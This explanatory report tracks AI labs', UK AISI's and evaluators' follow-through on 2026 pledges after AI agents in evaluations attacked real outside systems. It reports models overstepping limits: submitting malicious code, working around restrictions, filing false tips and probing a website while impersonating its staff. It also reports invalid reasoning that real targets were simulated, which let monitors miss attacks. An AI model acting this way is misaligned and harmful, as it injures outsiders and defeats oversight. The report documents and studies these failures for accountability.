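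As part of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were to assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms of their work and their findings. Unlike this investigation of its own accident, OpenAI's August pledge on third-party testing included neither outside assessors nor a promise of publication.

OpenAI's new internal rules of 26 August were more precise. They require monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An employee could easily tell whether OpenAI was following these rules, but the company didn't arrange for an outside check.

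Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, including standards for internet access. OpenAI mentioned the paper on 4 August, and Irregular confirmed the plan ten days later without giving a publication date. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the firm gave few details of the fixes it had already made. Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". This slightly overstates the problem, since outsiders could see whether the white paper was published, although they couldn't say it was late without a promised date.

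Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested until it had a new process for containing them. This was Irregular's strictest measure, but it wasn't in the post. A week later, Irregular publicly defended controlled internet access as sometimes critical for realistic tests and didn't mention a ban. Irregular hadn't publicly promised to keep the internet off, so it could restore access without breaking a pledge.

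Only Anthropic promised to publish a specific document by a near-exact date. On 30 July it said it would release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run "within the next week", so anyone could check for it on 6 August. It also promised, less specifically, to expand its monitoring of evaluation transcripts, improve its tools for investigating incidents and do "more rigorous assurance work" with vendors. It was discussing an independent review with METR. After UK AISI's disclosure, Country News reported that Anthropic was working with the institute and conducting its own investigation of that incident too.

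Anthropic gave much more detail on 31 August. It had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it said it was also following. By default, testers should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable and tell the model what it must not do, not just that it has no internet connection. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of scope.

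These practices cover the failures at both Irregular and UK AISI. They allow tests that need the internet, in which case Anthropic and the evaluator decide whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. But Anthropic didn't name the organisations that had agreed, promise to publish evidence that they were complying, or appoint an outside checker. It also didn't say that an evaluator would lose access for ignoring the practices.

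In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company would publish a full report on the incidents along with METR's complete findings, and by what date. Anthropic had said only that it would share more in the coming weeks.

### The case for vague wording

The organisations wrote most of these promises in a hurry. UK AISI published its account a week after discovering the incident. OpenAI learned of AISI's findings on 3 August and published its response the next day. Early disclosure was valuable because other testers using similar setups needed the warning. Requiring organisations to produce a complete plan with deadlines before disclosing an incident would probably delay disclosure.

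Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that haste leads to mistakes. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims, and attributed them partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Its first search had also missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. A detailed plan based on the July diagnosis might have fixed the network but neglected the models' behaviour.

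Some of the promises also depended on other organizations. OpenAI couldn't compel a government institute to attend a meeting, and neither Anthropic nor UK AISI could set the terms of METR's review alone. Lawyers may have urged caution as well. The Record noted that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and a company might worry that a detailed promise to fix something would look like an admission of fault.

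Experts also disagreed about whether safe testing required new practices. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought the field probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt's point applies to Irregular's open connection, while Fredrikson's applies to OpenAI's agents, which found previously unknown flaws.

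A company that is uncertain about a solution can reasonably leave the details open, but it should still set a date for reporting back. On 4 August, OpenAI could have promised to publish the results of its review by 30 September without knowing what they would be. If it needed longer, it could have used that date to explain why. Anthropic was under similar pressure when it set a deadline for its transcript.

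Time pressure also becomes a weaker explanation for the vagueness as the weeks pass. Irregular published its post 18 days after Anthropic notified it of the incidents, and still gave no date for the white paper. Companies also have an incentive to be vague, because they get credit for a pledge when public attention is greatest. Country News's report on the UK AISI incident quoted OpenAI's promise to convene the industry. Without a deadline, reporters would have no reason to ask on any particular day whether the meeting had taken place.

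## What was done about the August pledges by December 2026

In August 2026, UK AISI promised three changes to make its cyber tests safer but set no deadline, and on 1 October it reported that it had made all three. Anthropic also published several results within six weeks of making its promises. It is much harder to tell what happened to OpenAI's review and meeting or to Irregular's white paper. In October, agents again acted against an outsider's website, this time during a test involving a company that was not one of the four that had made promises.

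### UK AISI pauses its riskiest tests

After discovering the incident on 28 July, AISI cut off internal access to the most capable models and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. Most testing could resume in the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

By then AISI had finished what it called the first phase of its security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. It reported tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. It had promised these changes 58 days earlier.

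In October, AISI described the August pledges as changes it had committed to make before resuming its highest-risk tests. Its August blog post had listed the same changes without that condition. The condition partly makes up for the lack of a deadline. The invented company Alder promised to stop its evaluations if it missed a date, whereas AISI stopped first and restarted when it thought the work was good enough. Testing frontier models is AISI's main job, so it had good reason to avoid delay. But AISI judged its own work, and an organisation that badly wants to resume may accept weaker changes.

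The evidence that AISI made the changes is mostly its own statement, with a little outside support. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, that deliberately enabling internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber testing in July "but is no longer". Anthropic worked closely with AISI on the investigation, so it knows more than most outsiders, though it may have been repeating what AISI told it. This is enough to count AISI's pledge as kept, although AISI had resumed most but not all of its testing and was still expanding the security work in late October.

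On 1 December AISI published results from a demanding new cyber range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it had in July. GPT-6.2 Astra is recent enough that AISI probably tested it after the pause. So AISI still lowers safeguards to measure what models can do, and has to rely on its containment and monitoring to protect outsiders.

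Zero Energy also complicates one of AISI's August promises, to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. The range has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find, which makes it more like a real network but means it has no intended route in the usual sense. AISI may have confirmed in some other way that the range was solvable, and the two newer models have now shown that it is. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone out of scope in July, used all its attempts without solving its task, and AISI thinks this situation pushes models towards transgressive solutions. Checking the task design won't prevent it, because finding the upper limit of a model's ability requires some tasks that are too hard for the model.

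AISI had also said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have been missed. Its list of blog posts up to 26 October includes none devoted to the results. AISI could have reported them in another document, or the audit could still have been running, so the verdict is "cannot be determined".

### Why instructions and monitoring aren't enough

AISI promised to share more as its investigation continued, and it published a detailed study of the worst case 80 days later, on 23 October. The study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined why the model had attacked an open-source project. Its results help in judging which promised fixes are likely to work.

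On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers produced a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its commands, so the experiment couldn't hurt anyone. They also asked the model directly whether the attack was within the scope of the test.

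After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it outright not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

One cause AISI had named in August was that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. This experiment suggests that telling them helps a great deal, since the attacks stopped in 22 of 25 samples. An instruction is still a poor safeguard if a single attack can reach a real person. The researchers acknowledged that it might work better in the prompt that sets the task than in a summary.

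Their findings also raise a problem for live monitoring. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also keep this file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

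A monitor that reads this reasoning may treat it as true. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor, which checked transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident. Many attacks also involved no reasoning about harm that a monitor could catch. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit thought about harming real people or systems. AISI's monitoring will therefore work better if it also covers the agent's actions, such as which outside systems it contacts.

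The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, but the researchers thought this might be partly because it suspected an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In separate simulations that AISI reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

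The network controls are therefore the most important of AISI's three changes, because they still work when a model ignores an instruction or reasons its way to an attack. AISI (2026) made the same point when it announced the study, saying that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

The independent review by METR had also progressed. AISI and METR were still discussing its scope in August, and by late October AISI was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. No METR review appears in AISI's list of posts up to 26 October, and it is unclear whether METR finished by December. Some delay is understandable, since AISI and Anthropic had to agree terms that let only a few researchers at each organisation read the unredacted transcripts. The scope still matters a lot because transcripts from July can show METR what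 went wrong, but not whether the controls AISI built afterwards work.

### OpenAI's review and meeting

OpenAI pledged to review third-party testing and meet with other organisations "in the coming weeks". Judging by its earlier uses of that phrase, both were due by about the second week of September.

The closest thing to a published result came on 22 September, 49 days after the promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts. The document sets out four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. In one area, assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. In another, they would test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

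The safety cases are meant to cover evaluations as well as training and deployment, and OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether its staff followed the conditions in them. If a safety case for a cyber evaluation required a closed network, an assessor could check that the network was closed. That would be better than a private review because the assessor would be from outside OpenAI.

In August, OpenAI promised to review how it handles tests that outsiders run on its models, including isolation, passwords and incident reports. The September document is mainly about what outsiders should examine at OpenAI, and Constantin links it to a newer promise to open models to scrutiny earlier in their development. The August review may have influenced the document, or OpenAI may have completed the review without publishing anything, which its promise allowed. The verdict on the August promise is therefore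 "cannot be determined".

A news search also turned up no report of the meeting OpenAI promised, its participants or anything it produced. This is weak evidence that the meeting didn't happen, since OpenAI could have held a private call with a few institutes and testing firms. Any organisation it invited could confirm whether the meeting took place. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, but proposing standards doesn't fulfil the promise to convene the people who would have to agree on them. By November the company was also working with four outside assessors on a separate programme, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

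### Irregular's white paper and the Frontier Model Forum

It's also unclear whether Irregular had published its white paper by December, or what the final version recommends. The firm gave no publication date, so even if the paper hadn't come out by then, that wouldn't show the firm had broken its promise.

Irregular's August post does indicate what the paper might contain. The main subject was to be standards for internet access during tests before a model's release. The post also lists several early lessons:

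- Testers and developers should write down the setup and assumptions of each test, so that nobody is mistaken about whether a connection is open.
- Testers should recheck fictional company names before every run, because somebody may have registered a matching website since the last one.
- Organisations should agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident.

The second lesson is a good one, and it goes beyond the most obvious fix for the July incidents. A more careful search by Irregular would have found the real company's website, but only repeated checks would catch a site that appeared later.

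The firm also said in August that it was expanding manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. These steps would partly fulfil its promise to strengthen its test environments. But outsiders have no practical way to confirm them, because the work happens inside Irregular's systems and under contract to AI developers.

Irregular's clients may also affect when it publishes. The firm waited to publish its August post until all the customers involved had commented publicly. OpenAI planned to take part in the white paper, which could make the paper more useful but would also give another company a chance to delay it.

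The Frontier Model Forum made no pledge in August, though it would have been an obvious publisher for a joint statement on high-risk evaluations. On 10 September, the newest item on its *Publications* page was still a 31 July brief about AI agents and biological tools. This gap was not unusual, since the Forum had gone 11 weeks between briefs earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the Forum published a joint statement later in the autumn.

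AISI may have taken on part of this job. On 12 October it published a post on the technical practices that frontier AI organisations most urgently need and how it planned to develop them with industry. These shared practices would presumably take months to develop.

### Anthropic searches again and finds more

On 31 August, 32 days after promising to check its vendors more rigorously, Anthropic published the practices it was asking outside testers to adopt. The verdict on this promise is "partly", because Anthropic published the practices but no evidence that anyone was checking whether testers followed them.

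Anthropic's promise to improve its tools for investigating incidents produced a clearer result. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, reports that staff came across transcripts of the fourth incident in August while assembling files for METR. The company's July search had missed them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

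This is good evidence that Anthropic kept its promise to improve its investigations. Finding the four known incidents was a useful check on the method, though four cases are too few to show how often it misses one. Relying on Claude for the second stage is also a weakness. The models in these incidents had wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, and a similar model reviewing their reasoning might accept it.

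A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Willison quoted a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. The department didn't process them.

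In another case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, and the police that month called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The October cases don't necessarily contradict the September search, which ruled out only incidents at least as severe as the four already known. Anthropic described the impact of the new cases as minimal. But the police's complaint was fair. Anthropic had promised on 30 July to expand its monitoring, and on 31 August it said it was following its own new practices, which included live monitors for tests with reduced cyber safeguards. Much of the delay in Philadelphia came after the July promise, so the verdict on monitoring is "partly".

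Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a stricter measure than any it had promised in the summer. Under the August practices, tests with reduced cyber safeguards had no internet access by default, but the suspension implies that some other internal evaluations still had a live connection. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, which suggests that rules aimed only at the most capable models would miss some of these accidents.

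The suspension also has limits. Some of the October cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, and staff who use agents for ordinary work will often need the web. Keeping every evaluation offline could also make some scores falsely low. Anthropic will eventually have to decide which tests justify an internet connection, as AISI did.

Others also found traces of agents on their own sites. Willison quoted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as saying its investigation had found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents, including edits to its wikis. OpenAI's August review was supposed to establish clearer ways of notifying people about incidents, and outsiders would notice clearer notification in cases like this one.

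### Agents probe Epoch AI's website

The October incidents at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came from outside the four organisations that had made pledges. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data.

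Trajectory Labs doesn't appear to have broken any of the August pledges, because it hadn't made one. The events still suggest that the pledges had limited reach, since publishing a lesson doesn't ensure that other testers apply it. By October, anyone testing capable agents could have read several detailed accounts of agents attacking strangers, along with AISI's and Anthropic's advice on preventing it.

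This was an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A tester could reasonably have thought that neither AISI's promises nor Anthropic's August practices applied, because the former mainly concerned cyber ranges and the latter covered organisations testing Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. But an alignment evaluation may give an agent a tempting way to misbehave to see whether it takes it. That is an obvious reason to restrict any internet access the agent has, even if the test has nothing to do with hacking.

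### OpenAI pauses its most capable models

OpenAI later went much further than reviewing its procedures. In a post of 30 November by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, it disclosed that it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to concentrate on safety and security. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

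Pausing both evaluations and training is a more coherent response than pausing evaluations alone would have been. Pausing evaluations prevents accidents during them, but a company that kept training its models would make them more capable while learning less about them.

The summary doesn't connect the pause with OpenAI's August promises to improve how outsiders test its models and to develop shared practices with them, so it doesn't show that the company kept either promise. To judge how much the pause did for safe testing, outsiders would need to know when it began, which evaluations it stopped, and what had to change before they restarted. AISI disclosed at least the last of these details when it listed the changes it made before resuming.

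The same OpenAI post proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. According to ai-today.org, OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and what evidence would be enough to pass, so this proposal also needs a lot of work before anyone could check compliance.

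### What prompted the work

AISI and Anthropic made the most visible progress, and in both cases other work depended on it. AISI couldn't resume its riskiest tests until it had changed them. METR needed transcripts for its outside review, and while gathering them Anthropic discovered that its first search had been incomplete. The review therefore helped to correct the public record before METR had published any findings.

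As far as outsiders can tell, neither OpenAI nor Irregular was under comparable pressure to finish its work, a review for OpenAI and a white paper for Irregular. Neither had publicly said it would hold back tests or models until it finished. Semafor's source said Irregular had cut off internet access until it had a new containment process, but that process could be ready long before the white paper.

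Another plausible explanation for the difference is that AISI and Anthropic were largely changing their own systems and searching their own records, which they could do without anyone's agreement. A meeting depends on other people attending, and a white paper on industry practice is better if competitors and clients contribute, so both would probably have taken longer even with a deadline. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI and Irregular published no updates, since they could have posted a short one at any point.

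Each organisation also decided for itself when it had done enough. Another part of government helped AISI, and METR was waiting for transcripts from Anthropic, but no outsider could have compelled either organisation to finish.

The table counts days from 30 July for Anthropic, 4 August for AISI and OpenAI, and 14 August for Irregular. "None confirmed" means that a result has no confirmed date, though it may exist. This includes Anthropic's transcript of the Mythos 5 run, although anyone could have checked the company's website for it on 6 August.

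| Promise | Days to first public result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: restrict internet access, monitor tests live, redesign tests | 58 | Kept, mainly on AISI's own account |
| AISI: share further findings | 80 | Kept |
| AISI: audit past evaluations | None confirmed | Cannot be determined |
| AISI: independent review by METR | None confirmed | Partly; under way in late October |
| OpenAI: review its approach to third-party testing | None confirmed | Cannot be determined |
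| OpenAI: convene institutes, evaluators and other companies | None confirmed | Cannot be determined |
| Irregular: publish a white paper | None confirmed | Cannot be determined |
| Irregular: strengthen its test environments | 0, in general terms | Cannot be determined |
| Anthropic: release the Mythos 5 transcript within a week | None confirmed | Cannot be determined |
| Anthropic: check vendors more rigorously | 32 | Partly |
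| Anthropic: expand monitoring of evaluations | 32 | Partly |
| Anthropic: improve its tools for investigating incidents | 41 | Kept |

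## Outside evaluators, auditors and dated accords, September to December 2026

Most of the evidence that UK AISI and Anthropic kept their August pledges came from the two organisations themselves. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its staff, systems and documents as well as its models. This could produce better evidence. Companies also signed two government-backed accords that autumn. A 31 December deadline for auditors was later added to one of them.

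### What the chief executives promised

In an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for every leading company to give a team of evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company was following its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the main passage. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too.

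An evaluator with that much access could answer many questions the August pledges left open. For example, the public can't confirm that Anthropic follows its August practice of monitoring high-risk tests live, but an evaluator with an employee's login could look up which tests had a monitor and what happened after each alarm.

Leaders of other companies were less specific. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, links to posts by the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft as examples of companies calling for embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the xAI and Microsoft posts as signals of general support. Such support contains no pledge that outsiders could check.

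The Hugging Face break-in is the best argument for having evaluators work inside a company. Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release, but most of the activity in that incident came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Irregular's open network connection was one such risk, and testing Claude could not have revealed it.

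Evaluators had already tried the arrangement twice in 2026. In March, one METR employee with the right access spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days but couldn't examine some of the most important evidence. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

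### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
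| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that show up inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI had also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to assess its monitoring software again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what evaluators could see if their work required it, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The government institutes that tested GPT-5.5 in the spring had received only versions of the model.

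Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

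Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern straight to the committee. This arrangement is an improvement on the one METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve METR's report.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was used only internally. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal model, the board's committee would learn of it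 from the full report, but the public wouldn't.

Apollo's agreement also limits its use of what employees say. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule has a decent rationale, since casual remarks are often wrong and a formal statement is better evidence. But it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of information that evaluators enter a company to get.

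### Measured against the evaluators' own conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the head of Transluce and a METR employee. Transluce and METR stood to gain from better terms for evaluators. The letter sets out five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent and control what they publish. Companies should admit several organisations, let them be open about their methods and findings, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

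OpenAI clearly met the condition on numbers. It also met part of the condition on openness, because the signatories wanted evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board. But its right to remove information is broader than the letter allows, because "other non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator is likely to learn. The AI Evaluator Forum would limit removals to critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and would set a time limit for the process.

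Independence varies among the four. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The terms Transluce lists include a way to settle disputes but no promise that OpenAI won't sue an evaluator or end the work over an unwelcome finding.

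OpenAI fell furthest short on access. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee with a serious worry hesitate to get in touch.

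OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets, that their findings could create legal trouble, and that hosting them takes staff away from other work. They suggest vetting, supervision and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. A company might sensibly start with a small trial to see whether these precautions work. But Altman had promised employee-like access. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention his promise and, according to Mowshowitz, presented the programme as fulfilling a different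 commitment, which OpenAI had made at the White House.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, also recommend that evaluators remain in place continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They argue that models and safeguards change quickly, so an evaluator needs to see whether a fix still works. By this standard a six-week visit is a starting point. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

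### Why narrow access limits Apollo's conclusions

Before the pilot, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo follows this design. Apollo is to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them.
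- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

A single clear example would disprove the third claim. To support it, Apollo would need to examine a large, representative share of OpenAI's internal use, because a small sample could easily miss rare attempts. The first claim is similarly hard to support because it covers all of a model's training.

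On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that the company was acting as if the work covered only "one part of one model's training". The evaluators could still find something alarming in that part, but if they find nothing, they will have learned little about the rest of the training, let alone other models. Researchers at Nightingale also thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

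The public knows about this dispute because Apollo insisted on the right to discuss it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an essential part of the pilot was OpenAI's agreement that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Even if the pilot produces no firm conclusion about OpenAI's models, Apollo's use of this right has already provided evidence of how OpenAI is treating its promise.

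OpenAI has partly kept Altman's promise. It admitted credible evaluators and gave them more access than outsiders normally get, but one of them has said that its access isn't like an employee's, and another says its own work was narrowed by OpenAI after the announcement.

### METR moves into Anthropic

On 15 October, about a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

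EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the main terms of the arrangement. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum called for in its letter. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two defined beforehand. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. If METR disagreed, it could presumably complain in public, but it couldn't show readers the passage.

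In September, a month before Anthropic's announcement, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from such an audit. He also considered METR too small for the job and pointed out that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had.

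Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisor. The point about social ties is harder to judge. METR later published some sharp criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that the ties didn't stop it from speaking. The ties could still have affected which questions it asked or how much it trusted the answers, and outside readers can't check that.

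Amodei appears to have kept his promise so far, though the evidence is mainly Anthropic's account, with METR's reports as support. He also promised that the access would be ongoing, and it is too early to confirm that.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the autumn. Each concerns either Anthropic's August Risk Report, which argued that the danger from the company's models was low, or the speed of the company's research. Together they are the best available evidence of what a monitor inside or close to a company can establish, though none is an inspection of how Anthropic runs high-risk evaluations.

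Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and without embedded access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Relying on the models' limited capability for reassurance is worrying, since they keep getting more capable.

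The review is also relevant to the August pledges. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had promised on 30 July to expand its monitoring. METR's finding describes the starting point for that expansion and doesn't establish how much monitoring improved afterwards.

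The other two assessments appeared on 5 November and drew on much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

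METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a company that uses its models to help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

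The result depends quite heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on a speed-up of about two for well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

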